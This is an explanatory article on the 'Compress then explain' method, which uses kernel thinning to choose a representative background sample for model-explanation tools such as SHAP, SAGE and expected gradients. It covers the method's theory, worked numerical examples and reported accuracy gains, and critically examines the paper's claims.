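# Compress then explain: estimating explanations of machine-learning models from a compressed data sample

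## Why an explanation depends on the data points sampled

Many tools that explain a machine-learning model average its output over data. Averaging over a whole dataset is slow, so they usually average over a few points picked at random, and a different random pick gives a somewhat different explanation of the same prediction. Compress then explain (CTE) instead uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to pick a small subset that resembles the whole dataset, then runs the explanation tool as usual.

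Hubert Baniecki, Giuseppe Casalicchio, Bernd Bischl and Przemysław Biecek introduced the method in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. They posted it as a preprint on arXiv in June 2024 and presented it at a workshop at ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference. In the workshop abstract, they claimed the same accuracy from fewer model evaluations. For the version at ICLR 2025, another such conference, they added a claim about the stability of explanations and a theoretical link between explaining models and compressing data. ICLR gave the paper a spotlight presentation, according to *Compress Then Explain* (2025), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where Bischl is a director and Casalicchio a junior member. Biecek is a professor at the University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology. His web page, *AI is broken,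 and we are here to fix it*, lists Baniecki as a doctoral student in his research group.

### Explanations that average over data

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it moved one prediction. Suppose a model scores loan applications from income, debt and age, and rejects one applicant. An attribution might assign most of the low score to debt. Calculating that number requires the score the model would have given without the applicant's debt, but most models cannot run with an input missing. The score is usually estimated by keeping the applicant's income and age, substituting the debts of other people in the dataset one at a time, and averaging the resulting scores.

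This procedure is feature marginalization. Write x_s for the features held fixed, X_rest for the others, and p for the distribution that supplies their values. The marginalized output is then

$$f(x_s; p) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_s, X_{rest})\right], \qquad X_{rest} \sim p.$$

In practice, p is a finite list of data points, called the background data, and the expectation is a plain average over that list. A different list gives a different average, which causes the sampling error that CTE is meant to reduce.

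Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP, a family of feature attributions, from such averages and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A set of features kept at their real values is a coalition. Adding feature i to a coalition S changes the marginalized output by some amount, and the SHAP value of i is a weighted average of those changes over every coalition that leaves i out:

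$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_S \left[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}; p) - f(x_S; p)\right], \qquad w_S = \frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}$$

Here d is the number of features in the model and s is the number in the coalition S. The weights are equivalent to revealing the features one at a time and averaging over all possible orders. The SHAP values of a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output.

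SAGE applies the same arithmetic to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, start from the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For each coalition, they take the loss from always outputting the model's average prediction and subtract the loss when the model has only the coalition's features. The Shapley values of that difference are the SAGE values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cautions that a high global Shapley score does not by itself justify selecting a feature for a new model.

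Expected gradients needs a model with gradients, typically a neural network. It extends an older method, integrated gradients, which travels in a straight line from a reference input to the real one and accumulates the model's gradient along the way. The choice of reference is awkward. With an all-black image as the reference, black pixels can never come out as important. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore average over many references x′ drawn from the data D, and over positions α along each line:

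$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Feature effects are curves or surfaces that show how a model's average prediction changes with one or two features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the partial dependence plot as the most popular kind. To draw one, an analyst sets a feature to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. This average, which is the output marginalized over the other features, gives one point on the curve. The analyst then repeats the process for the feature's other values.

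### A worked example with one feature

Suppose we want to explain the output of the one-feature model f(x) = x² at x = 5, and the dataset is the eight whole numbers from 0 to 7. The only coalition without the feature is the empty one, which has weight 1 in the Shapley formula. The SHAP value is therefore the model's output at 5 minus its average output over the background data.

The squares of 0 to 7 sum to 140, so the average output over the full dataset is 17.5. The output at 5 is 25, so the SHAP value is 25 − 17.5 = 7.5. This means the value 5 pushes the prediction above the average. Now suppose the explainer may use only two background points.

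| Background data | Average output | SHAP value at 5 | Distance from the full-data value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 42.5 | −17.5 | 25 |
| 1 and 6 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

With 6 and 7 as background, the explanation reverses, and the same input in the same model now appears to lower the prediction. The pair 1 and 6 has one point from each end of the range and the same mean as the full dataset, 3.5, and it gives an explanation within 1 of the full-data value. Both pairs require the same amount of computation.

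The pair 6 and 7 is an unlucky draw, but bad draws are fairly common, since 7 of the 28 pairs of different points in this dataset give a negative SHAP value. The random estimate is correct on average over all draws, but any one draw can be far off. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 16.7, so the average of two independent draws has a standard error of about 11.8, which is larger than the 7.5 it is meant to help measure. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so halving it takes four times as many.

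Expected gradients gives the same answers here. Integrating the gradient of x² from a reference x′ to 5 gives 25 − x′², and averaging over references gives 25 minus the average output. An error in the average over data affects any method that compares an input with that average, so the sign reversal is not specific to Shapley values.

When a model has several features, an unrepresentative background set distorts many of the terms in the Shapley formula at once, because SHAP explainers normally use the same set for every coalition. The errors can cancel in the differences between coalitions, or they can accumulate on particular features and change which one ranks as most important. MCML cites changes in importance rankings as a practical reason to care about the problem.

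The value 7.5 is "right" only in the sense that it is the full-data explanation, the one an analyst would get with every available data point in the background. The approximation error is the distance from this value. Researchers also disagree about whether marginalization is the right way to remove a feature. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional expectation, which would fill in the rejected applicant's debt only from people with similar income and age, and they reach the simpler average by assuming that features are independent. Covert and colleagues use the same shortcut, which can give the model combinations of values that no real case would have, a side effect they call undesirable. Apley objects to partial dependence plots for the same reason and proposes accumulated local effects, which avoid extrapolating to such combinations. A better background sample brings an explanation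 closer to the full-data one, so if the full-data explanation relies on implausible combinations, the improved estimate will too.

### Why people sample

With eight data points nobody would need to sample. The trouble is the number of times the explainer has to run the model, which for SHAP is roughly

inputs to explain × coalitions × background points.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much SHAP explanations vary from run to run, reports one configuration that took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. It explained 9,000 inputs from a credit dataset with ten features, using all 1,024 (2^10) possible coalitions of features and 100 background points, which makes about 920 million model evaluations. The dataset has 45,000 rows, so 36,000 remain after setting aside the 9,000 inputs. Using all 36,000 as the background would multiply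 the count by 360, to about 330 billion evaluations, and take close to a year at the same speed.

Of the three factors, the background is the easiest to cut, because the user wants the inputs explained and dropping coalitions introduces its own error. So explainers shrink the background, mostly by random sampling, drawing points independently and with equal chance. Baniecki and colleagues find this practice across a broad range of explanation algorithms, and it is often a default that the user never sees. In the SHAP software library, explainers such as ExactExplainer and TreeExplainer cut any background dataset of more than 100 rows down to 100, picked uniformly at random. Users who supply a larger background also see a warning that it could slow the run, with a recommendation to use either a random sample or k-means clustering, which replaces groups of similar points with their centres.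 Hwang and colleagues chose 100 points to match the size widely used in SHAP's official tutorials and documentation.

The researchers who invented these methods also rely on samples. Covert and colleagues ran SAGE with a fixed set of 512 background points on three of their five datasets, including a bank-marketing dataset with about 45,000 rows. They used 128 points for MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Only their breast-cancer dataset, with 334 training examples, was small enough for them to use every one. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for the attribution maps of their image classifiers.

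### Background data, foreground data and coalitions

These calculations use data points in two roles. Background data supply the values for absent features, and foreground data are the inputs whose individual explanations are combined into a global one. SHAP uses only background data to explain a single loan decision. SAGE uses both, so when an explainer samples them at random, either sample may be unrepresentative.

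Covert and colleagues' algorithm for SAGE uses foreground and background data in separate loops. The outer loop picks a foreground point with its correct label, shuffles the features, and adds them to the coalition one at a time. After each addition, an inner loop fills in the remaining features from background data and averages the model's outputs. The algorithm then credits the newest feature with the drop in loss. Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of the result falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of outer-loop passes, and they use this to compute confidence intervals for SAGE values and to decide when to stop.

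That guarantee holds however few background draws the inner loop makes, but their proof that the estimates converge on the correct values also requires the number of inner draws to grow without limit. If an analyst fixes 512 background points and keeps running the outer loop, the intervals will therefore narrow around the SAGE values for those 512 points. If the points represent the dataset badly, the intervals will not show it, and more passes will not correct the resulting error.

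The random order of the features is a separate source of variation. A computer can evaluate all 1,024 coalitions of ten features, but thirty features have more than a billion, so explainers evaluate only a sample. SHAP values for the same prediction can therefore differ between runs even when the background is identical. CTE changes which data points the explainer uses as background and, if the analyst wants, as foreground. It does not change how coalitions are sampled, so any error from untried coalitions remains.

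## Choosing a representative sample and running the explainer on it

CTE's compression algorithm returns the row numbers of a small subset, or coreset, and the analyst passes those rows to the explainer in place of a random sample. In Baniecki and colleagues' code examples for SHAP and SAGE, the change takes three lines of Python.

### Preparing the features

The compression algorithm measures how similar two rows are by the straight-line distance between them. If a loan dataset records income in dollars and age in years, a $1,000 difference in income counts for far more than a 40-year difference in age, and the coreset will cover the range of incomes but not the other features. The features therefore need a common scale. For 48 of their test datasets, Baniecki and colleagues dropped features with a single value or a different value in every row, filled in missing values with the feature's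 mean, and standardized each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Categories such as occupation have no natural distances. "Compress then explain" uses target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome among its rows, so occupations with similar default rates end up close together. It also suggests two alternatives: leaving categorical features out of the compression, or target-encoding them for the compression only. Both work because the algorithm returns row numbers, so the explainer can still receive the original rows. If occupation is left out, however, the coreset can miss some occupations altogether. Every coreset point is still a real row, whereas a k-means centre is an average and may describe an impossible applicant, such as one who is 40% self-employed.

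For text and images, the analyst can compress embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input. Baniecki and colleagues compressed 25,000 film reviews using 768 numbers per review from a language model's last layer before its classifier, and 50,000 photographs using 512 numbers each from an image classifier. A small sample of text leaves out many rare words, so they used eight times the usual number of reviews when combining explanations of single reviews into one importance score per word. Even so, in the example they show, the coreset had no review containing "disgrace", and the random sample had none containing "superbly".

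### Measuring the match between a coreset and the data

A kernel turns the distance between two points into a similarity. CTE uses the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. Baniecki and colleagues use σ = √(2d) for d features, a setting they take from Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Distribution Compression in Near-Linear Time*. It suits standardized data, where the squared distance between two random rows averages 2d and the similarity at that distance is about 0.61. With a much narrower kernel nearly all rows would look unrelated, and with a much wider one they would all look alike. For features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in five of the authors' benchmark datasets, the same setting is rather wide. No two rows can then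 have a similarity below 0.78, and the comparison depends mostly on the features' means.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to compare two sets of points. The kernel defines a class of smooth functions, built from sums of Gaussian bumps, and a measure of each function's size, written ‖h‖. MMD is the largest gap between a function's average over the full data P and its average over the coreset Q, among functions of size at most 1:

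$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\lVert h\rVert\le 1}\left|\mathbb{E}_P\,h-\mathbb{E}_Q\,h\right|$$

Nobody has to search through the functions, because the maximum has a closed form. With x and x′ running over the full data and z and z′ over the coreset,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\text{mean } k(x,x')-2\,\text{mean } k(x,z)+\text{mean } k(z,z').$$

The middle term rewards a coreset for lying close to the data, and the last term penalizes it for clumping.

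For the whole numbers from 0 to 7 again, there is one feature, so σ² is 2 and the kernel is exp(−(x−y)²/4). For the pair 6 and 7, the squared MMD is 0.383 − 0.665 + 0.889 = 0.607, so the MMD is 0.78. For 1 and 6, the squared MMD is 0.383 − 0.763 + 0.501 = 0.121, so the MMD is 0.35. Most of the difference comes from the last term, because 6 and 7 are neighbours that largely duplicate each other. *Low-Rank Thinning* (Carrell, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the average squared MMD of a random subset, which implies an MMD of about 0.51 for a typical random pair here.

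### How kernel thinning picks the points

A real dataset has too many possible subsets to try them all. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) introduced an algorithm that gets close to the best MMD by repeated halving. It goes through the rows in pairs and sends one row of each pair to each half. A weighted coin decides which row goes where, favouring the choice that offsets the imbalance built up so far. The algorithm splits each half in the same way until it has many candidate coresets of the target size. It then adds an ordinary sample to the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest MMD to the full data. Finally, it takes each point in that coreset in turn and replaces it with the row that lowers the MMD most, if any does.

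Suppose the algorithm runs on the numbers 0 to 7 and every coin lands on the favoured side. The first round of halving separates the even numbers from the odd ones, because putting neighbours in different halves avoids clumps. The second round splits these halves into {0, 4}, {2, 6}, {1, 5} and {3, 7}. Of these, {2, 6} and {1, 5} tie for the lowest MMD, at 0.289. Starting from {2, 6}, the algorithm finds no better replacement for 2, but replacing 6 with 5 lowers the MMD to 0.285. Starting from {1, 5}, it replaces 1 with 2 and reaches the same pair, {2, 5}, which has the lowest MMD of all 28 possible pairs.

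The candidates include an ordinary sample. The algorithm keeps the best candidate and then accepts only improvements, so the result never has a higher MMD than that sample. Two runs can still return different coresets because the algorithm uses random coin flips.

### How quickly the error falls

Random-sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so √n random points have an error of order n^(−1/4), while √n points from kernel thinning can reach order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000, both methods keep 100 points, and the error is roughly 0.1 for random sampling and 0.01 for kernel thinning, before constants and logarithms. The logarithms matter at this size. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) gives a guarantee for a single function that includes a factor of √(log n), which is about 3 here.

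That guarantee does not weaken as the number of features grows, but it covers only functions in the kernel's smooth class. Baniecki and colleagues trained tree ensembles, which have jumps, and neural networks with ReLU units, which have kinks, so strictly speaking neither kind of model is covered. For arbitrary bounded functions, Dwivedi and Mackey prove an error rate only about as good as that of random sampling, and their proof requires a modified kernel. In their experiments on Gaussian data with up to 100 dimensions, however, kernel thinning also reduced the error for functions outside the class, including one with kinks.

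The guarantee for MMD is weaker because it must hold for every function in the class at once. With a Gaussian kernel and ten features, the bound contains (log n)^8.5, which exceeds 100 million at n = 10,000, so it offers no practical assurance at that size. Carrell and colleagues explain why the algorithm can still do well with many features. They prove bounds that depend on how close the kernel's table of similarities is to low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of it. If 50 features vary along only a few directions, the error depends on those directions.

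### Compress++ for large datasets

Kernel thinning compares every row with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Shetty and colleagues' Compress++ avoids most of these comparisons by splitting the data into four parts, compressing each part the same way, joining the results and halving the combined set. This produces an intermediate coreset of 2^g√n points, which kernel thinning then reduces to √n. CTE sets g = 4, so the intermediate coreset is 16 times the size of the final one.

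With 16,384 rows, for example, the splitting ends at 64 blocks of 256 rows. Compress++ joins the blocks in fours and halves each group from 1,024 rows to 512. It repeats this twice to reach 2,048 rows, which kernel thinning reduces to 128. If halving m rows takes m² kernel evaluations, the total is about 54 million, compared with 268 million for kernel thinning on all the rows. The saving grows with n, because the running time of Compress++ is of order n log³ n. Shetty and colleagues found that Compress++ took 1.5 minutes instead of 20 for 65,000 points in 10 dimensions, and less than an hour instead of more than a day for 250,000 points in 100 dimensions.

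Compress++ gives up some accuracy for this speed. Shetty and colleagues prove that the MMD guarantee worsens by at most a factor of 4, but only if g is large enough, which by their formula means g = 7 for 20,000 rows. Setting g = 4 meets a different condition, under which the guarantee for any single function in the class worsens by at most a factor of √2. In their experiments with g = 4, Compress++ matched or nearly matched the MMD of full kernel thinning.

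Newer algorithms have not made Compress++ an obviously poor choice. Carrell and colleagues introduced Gram-Schmidt thinning, which removes a logarithmic factor from the error guarantee but takes time proportional to n³. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on Gram-Schmidt thinning's rate by more than a constant, so a better way of choosing equally weighted points would add little. In *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026) reviewed thinning methods for a different application and chose two built on the Compress routine inside Compress++, because the others they considered took at least quadratic time.

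Weighting the points in a coreset could improve compression further. *Debiased Distribution Compression* (Li, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2024) matches the error guarantee of √n equally weighted points using a number of weighted points that grows only as a power of log n. *Weighted quantization using MMD* (2025) proposes other weighted methods, whose computation per step grows linearly with the size of the dataset. CTE could use these methods only if the explainer computed weighted averages over its background data, but the published CTE code passes it rows without weights.

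### Passing the coreset to the explainer

Baniecki and colleagues keep a coreset of about √n points, as the theory of kernel thinning suggests, which means 32 from 1,000 rows and 128 from 20,000. A dataset of n rows is itself a sample from a wider population and represents it with an error of order n^(−1/2), so a coreset with an error of about the same order loses little. An analyst can keep more points to get closer to the full-data explanation, but Baniecki and colleagues left larger coresets for future work.

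SHAP uses the coreset as background data, expected gradients uses it as reference points, and a partial dependence plot averages the model's outputs over the coreset's rows. In SAGE, the coreset can serve as background only, with the full labelled dataset as foreground, or as both. Using it for both saves more computation but adds a second source of error, and the paper reports a smaller average advantage over random sampling in that case.

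SAGE also needs a label for each foreground point. The analyst chooses rows by compressing the features alone, then looks up the labels of those rows. Ignoring the labels during compression can matter when one outcome is rare. If 2% of loans default, a coreset of 128 should contain two or three defaults, and one more or one fewer changes the coreset's default rate noticeably. Baniecki and colleagues suggest stratifying the compression by label as a future improvement. *Conditional Distribution Compression via the Kernel Conditional Mean Embedding* (2025) presents algorithms that compress features and labels jointly. Baniecki and colleagues have not tested such a coreset with SAGE.

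### From a low MMD to an accurate explanation

Kernel thinning never runs the model, so it needs some argument that a low MMD makes explanations more accurate. Baniecki and colleagues offer two propositions. Proposition 1 concerns the marginalized output, the average that SHAP computes for each coalition. If the model's output never exceeds C_f in absolute value, then

$$\left|f(x_s;p)-f(x_s;q)\right|\le C_f\cdot\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}(p,q),$$

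where p is the full data and q the coreset. The weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1, and each term is a difference between two marginalized outputs, so the error in a SHAP value is at most twice the largest error in those outputs. Proposition 2 makes the same claim for a global explanation that averages local ones over foreground data. There the constant C_g bounds the length of the local explanation vector. The proof holds the background fixed, so when SAGE uses the coreset in both roles, the background error comes on top.

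The hat on MMD marks a particular version. The authors replace each data point with a small bump, which turns both samples into smooth densities p̂ and q̂, and take the square root of the integral of (p̂ − q̂)². For Gaussian bumps this equals the MMD of a Gaussian kernel up to a constant factor. Writing z for the absent features, the proof of Proposition 1 is one line:

$$\left(\int f(x_s,z)\,(\hat p(z)-\hat q(z))\,dz\right)^2\le\int f(x_s,z)^2\,dz\cdot\int(\hat p(z)-\hat q(z))^2\,dz\le C_f^2\cdot\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2$$

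The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz (the squared integral of a product is at most the product of the integrals of the squares), which always holds. The second replaces the integral of f² with C_f², which is valid in general only if the region of integration has a volume of at most 1. The proposition does not state this condition, and without it the bound can fail.

Suppose a dataset with one feature is spread evenly from 0 to 200, and a poor coreset covers only 0 to 100. The model outputs 1 below 100 and −1 above it, so C_f is 1. Its average output is 0 over the dataset and 1 over the coreset, so the coreset's error is 1. Ignoring slight blurring at the edges, the two densities differ by 1/200 across the whole range, so the integral of the squared difference is 1/200 and its square root is about 0.07. Proposition 1 would therefore cap the error at about 0.07, although the actual error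 is 1.

Multiplying the bound by the square root of the region's volume corrects it. In this example, the corrected bound is √200 × 0.07 = 1, which is exactly the true error. The proof has a similar gap where it moves from the absent features to whole rows, because the densities of two samples can differ more over some of the features than over all of them. Using the volume of the whole feature space closes both gaps but makes the constant much larger. For ten standardized features that each range from −2 to 2, the volume is 4^10, so the bound grows by a factor of 1,024. Scaling the features to between 0 and 1 keeps the data in a region of volume 1, but the bumps extend past its edges.

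Even a correct bound describes the worst case, and a particular model can behave quite differently. One example is the model f(x) = x² on the numbers 0 to 7, where errors are measured from the full-data SHAP value of 7.5.

| Background pair | MMD to the full data | Error in the SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 0.78 | 25 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.29 | 3 |

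The pair that kernel thinning selected, 2 and 5, has the lowest MMD but three times the error of 1 and 6. Both pairs have the right mean, 3.5, but the average of x² also depends on how spread out the points are. The full data has a variance of 5.25, which is closer to the 6.25 of 1 and 6 than to the 2.25 of 2 and 5. The pair 3 and 5 has an even smaller error, but only by luck, because its mean is too high and its variance too low, and the two errors nearly cancel.

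Lower MMD helps on average. Of the 28 pairs, the 14 with the lowest MMD have a mean error of 6.9, and the other 14 have a mean error of 11.4. An analyst who knew that the model was x² could choose a better pair than kernel thinning does, but finding it would mean running the model on the full data, which sampling is supposed to avoid.

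## How much accuracy and computing time it saves

On five standard datasets, explanations computed from a coreset were 20–45% closer to the full-data explanation than those from a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need roughly two to three times as many points to be as accurate. Both figures come from Baniecki and colleagues, who tested CTE on four explanation methods and more than 50 datasets.

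### How the authors measured the error

Five of the datasets come from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods that supplies a trained neural network with each dataset. The other 48 come from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, and the authors trained their own models on these. For the datasets with fewer features, they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

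| Datasets | Model | Explanations tested |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from OpenXAI | Neural network supplied with the benchmark | SHAP, SAGE |
| 30 from OpenML with fewer than 32 features | XGBoost with 200 trees | SHAP, SAGE, feature effects |
| 18 from OpenML with 32 features or more | Neural network with two hidden layers | Expected gradients |

For each dataset, the authors computed a full-data explanation from the validation rows, which the model had not seen in training. They then computed the same explanation from a coreset, from a random sample, and from points chosen by a clustering method, and measured the mean absolute error of each against the full-data explanation. They repeated each subset-based run 33 times.

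For large datasets, the reference comes from a subset 20 times the size of the coreset, so it is itself an estimate. If that subset was chosen at random, the reference's error is about 22% (1/√20) of the error of a random sample the size of the coreset. This is too small to hide a large difference between two methods, but it makes small differences harder to trust.

### Results on the OpenXAI datasets

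SHAP and SAGE each have two common estimators. The permutation version adds features in random orders, and the kernel version fits a regression to the model's outputs for many coalitions of features. The table gives the results for four of the five datasets. Each cell gives the mean error and its standard deviation over the repeats, first for random sampling and then for CTE, followed by the reduction in the mean. The errors are rescaled to make them readable, so the useful comparison is within a cell.

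| Dataset and validation rows | Kernel-SHAP | Permutation-SHAP | Kernel-SAGE | Permutation-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), 1,235 | 10±4 → 6±2 (40%) | 11±4 → 6±2 (45%) | 29±17 → 18±9 (38%) | 28±16 → 17±8 (39%) |
| Gaussian (synthetic), 1,250 | 13±2 → 8±1 (38%) | 15±2 → 11±1 (27%) | 52±27 → 30±7 (42%) | 52±26 → 29±7 (44%) |
| HELOC (home-equity credit), 1,975 | 67±15 → 41±7 (39%) | 72±13 → 48±6 (33%) | 34±10 → 27±6 (21%) | 29±11 → 21±6 (28%) |
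| Give Me Some Credit, 20,442 | 23±6 → 14±3 (39%) | 25±5 → 17±3 (32%) | 30±13 → 18±5 (40%) | 28±14 → 16±5 (43%) |

The fifth dataset, which concerns incomes in census data, falls in the same range. CTE also did better at identifying the most important features.

On three of the four datasets, the gain is smaller for Permutation-SHAP than for Kernel-SHAP. One likely reason is that Permutation-SHAP uses only ten random feature orders by default, which adds error that a better background sample cannot remove.

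With CTE, the standard deviations of the error fall by 40–74%, about half on average. For an analyst who runs the explainer once, this may matter as much as the lower mean. With Kernel-SAGE on the synthetic dataset, a run one standard deviation worse than average has an error of 79 with random sampling and 37 with CTE. The authors call this an improvement in stability, but it describes the size of the error, not how closely the explanations from different runs agree. Two runs can both have an error of 30 and still differ from each other if they miss the reference in different directions.

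These gains are much smaller than the theoretical rates might suggest, though those rates ignore constants and logarithms. For 10,000 rows, the rates imply a tenfold advantage, but the largest reduction in the table is less than twofold. In theory, the advantage should also grow with the fourth root of the number of rows, so it should double between COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit. The table shows no such growth, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

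### What a smaller error is worth in data points

The error of a random sample of m points falls in proportion to 1/√m. To cut that error by a fraction r, an analyst has to multiply the number of points by

$$\frac{1}{(1-r)^2}.$$

Reducing the error by 20% is therefore equivalent to using 1.6 times as many random points, a 30% reduction to using 2 times as many, and a 45% reduction to using 3.3 times as many. If untried coalitions also contribute to the error, extra data points help less than the formula implies, so the true saving is somewhat larger.

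In the paper's abstract, Baniecki and colleagues write that CTE "often" reaches the same error with two to three times fewer samples. MCML's list of highlights repeats the claim without "often". By the formula, a saving of two to three times requires an error reduction of 29% to 42%. Of the 16 results in the table above, ten are in that range, three are above it and three are below. The weakest result, for Kernel-SAGE on the home-equity data, is equivalent to using 1.6 times as many points.

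The authors also checked the claim by giving random sampling more points. For the XGBoost models, their charts compare a coreset with random samples up to four times its size. On a California housing dataset, for example, the coreset has 64 points and the largest random sample has 256. CTE improved the estimates of feature effects on all 30 of these datasets, and the results for SHAP and SAGE agreed with those from OpenXAI.

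The authors ranked the methods on all 48 pairs of an OpenML dataset and a model, using six estimators in total, and averaged the ranks. CTE often matched random samples two to three times as large. It also ranked better than random sampling on the standard deviation of the error. Ranking puts very different explanations on a common scale but discards the size of each difference. The authors write that CTE "guarantees" more stable estimates than random sampling, which is too strong a claim to base on an average over experiments.

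### Expected gradients on images

The clearest evidence outside SHAP and SAGE comes from expected gradients on image datasets. CTE reduced the error by 35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 21% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With 33 repeats, none of these differences is plausibly due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰ for each). By the formula, random sampling would need 2.4, 2.8 and 1.6 times as many points to match these reductions. The saving on CIFAR-10 is therefore below the two- to threefold saving the paper reports for the image datasets as a group.

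Each reference point saved avoids 50 gradient evaluations per image, because the software evaluates the gradient at 50 positions on the line from each reference point to the input. With 128 reference points, explaining one image takes 6,400 evaluations. By the formula, a random sample would need about 356 points to reach the same accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, or about 17,800 evaluations.

The models in these tests were small networks that read an image as a plain list of pixel values, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. For photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection, which were compressed as embeddings, "Compress then explain" reports only the MMD and the running time. The coreset matched the data far better than a random sample did, but these results don't show how much that would improve an explanation of a large image classifier.

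### The time compression takes

Compressing 1,000 rows to 32 took less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, and compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. Explainers are much slower. Kernel-SHAP took 30 minutes to explain about 9,000 predictions with 128 background points, and about 60 times as long, or about 30 hours, with the full data. If a random sample needs two to three times as many points as a compressed one for the same accuracy, and running time grows in proportion, the explanation would take 60 to 90 minutes instead of 30.

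The overhead matters more to someone who wants to explain only a few predictions. Thirty minutes for 9,000 predictions is 0.2 seconds each, so one second of compression takes as long as explaining five predictions. Doubling a random background instead would add 0.2 seconds per prediction, so compression saves time overall after about five predictions. The analyst can also save and reuse the coreset, since it depends on the data and not on the model or the input.

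Compression takes longer when each row has many features. Compressing the embeddings of the ImageNet photographs and the film reviews took about 5 to 10 seconds.

### Why clustering did worse

Clustering is the obvious alternative to CTE, because it is also meant to cover the data with a few typical points. "Compress then explain" compares CTE with k-medoids, a clustering method that divides the rows into groups and keeps the most central row of each. K-medoids often gave a larger error than CTE, and it did not consistently match the data better than random sampling.

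This is probably because each group contributes one point, however many rows it contains. Suppose 90 loan applicants have debts of about $1,000 and ten have debts of about $50,000. The average debt is $5,900. If the sample were two medoids, one from each group, its average would be $25,500, and the explainer would compare every applicant with a population far more indebted than the real one. Weighting the medoids by group size would correct this, if the explainer accepted weights.

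Kernel thinning had the lowest MMD on all five OpenXAI datasets, as expected, since it is designed to reduce MMD. It also did better on three measures it does not optimize: total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance. The first two are impractical to estimate for many features together, so the paper computes them one feature at a time and averages the three worst mismatches. Those two results therefore do not test whether the coreset preserves combinations of features, such as high debt with low income.

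The comparison does not settle whether CTE beats the k-means summary that the SHAP library recommends, because the authors tested only k-medoids.

### Where the gain is smaller or unclear

When the coreset serves as both foreground and background, SAGE benefits less, and the errors can be much larger. On a dataset of diamond prices, the error scale in the paper's chart for Permutation-SAGE runs to about 0.012 when only the background is compressed, and to about 0.06 when the coreset is also the foreground. On a dataset of football players from the FIFA video games, the scales differ by a factor of nearly 20. An analyst who has enough computing time to keep the full foreground should probably do so.

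The test on a language model gave no clear result. For the film reviews, the authors computed word importance with LIME, which removes words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Even samples with eight times the usual number of reviews miss some words, which makes the mean absolute error misleading. An explanation containing a single word with nearly the right score would have an error close to zero. The authors therefore removed rare words from the comparison in stages and reported how many words each sample covered, but they acknowledge that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two such explanations.

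"Compress then explain" leaves out datasets with fewer than about 1,000 validation rows, on the grounds that sampling matters little there. The paper's timings support this. For 1,000 inputs, Kernel-SHAP took about ten seconds with 32 background points and about 30 times as long with the full data, and many analysts could wait those five minutes.

The paper's illustrations also need careful reading because they are selective. The appendix shows single explanations in which CTE's error is 38% to 86% lower than that of random sampling. By the formula, an 86% reduction would be equivalent to using 51 times as many points, far more than is typical. Random sampling varies so much from run to run that a single pair of explanations can show almost any ratio. For Kernel-SAGE on the synthetic dataset, CTE's mean error is 30. That is 72% lower than the error of 106 from a random draw two standard deviations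 worse than average, but higher than the error of 25 from a draw one standard deviation better than average. The main text is less selective, but its charts for XGBoost show only three of the 30 datasets, with marked savings of three to four times.

All these results come from one configuration of the algorithm, with a Gaussian kernel and no tuning. This suggests that CTE is a good default, because the authors did not adjust it for each dataset. It could also be improved, particularly on the OpenXAI datasets, for which the standard kernel is rather wide. The authors list stratifying by label, other kernels and tuning as future work. They also suggest choosing points with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. Unlike kernel thinning, such a method would take the model into account.

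## Whether the explanations become more reliable

People who want a reliable explanation often want something other than a small approximation error. They may want the same answer when they run the tool again, or an answer that correctly describes what the model does. CTE aims to reduce approximation error, and it may also make explanations more repeatable. It cannot make them more faithful to the model, because faithfulness also depends on how the explainer treats absent features.

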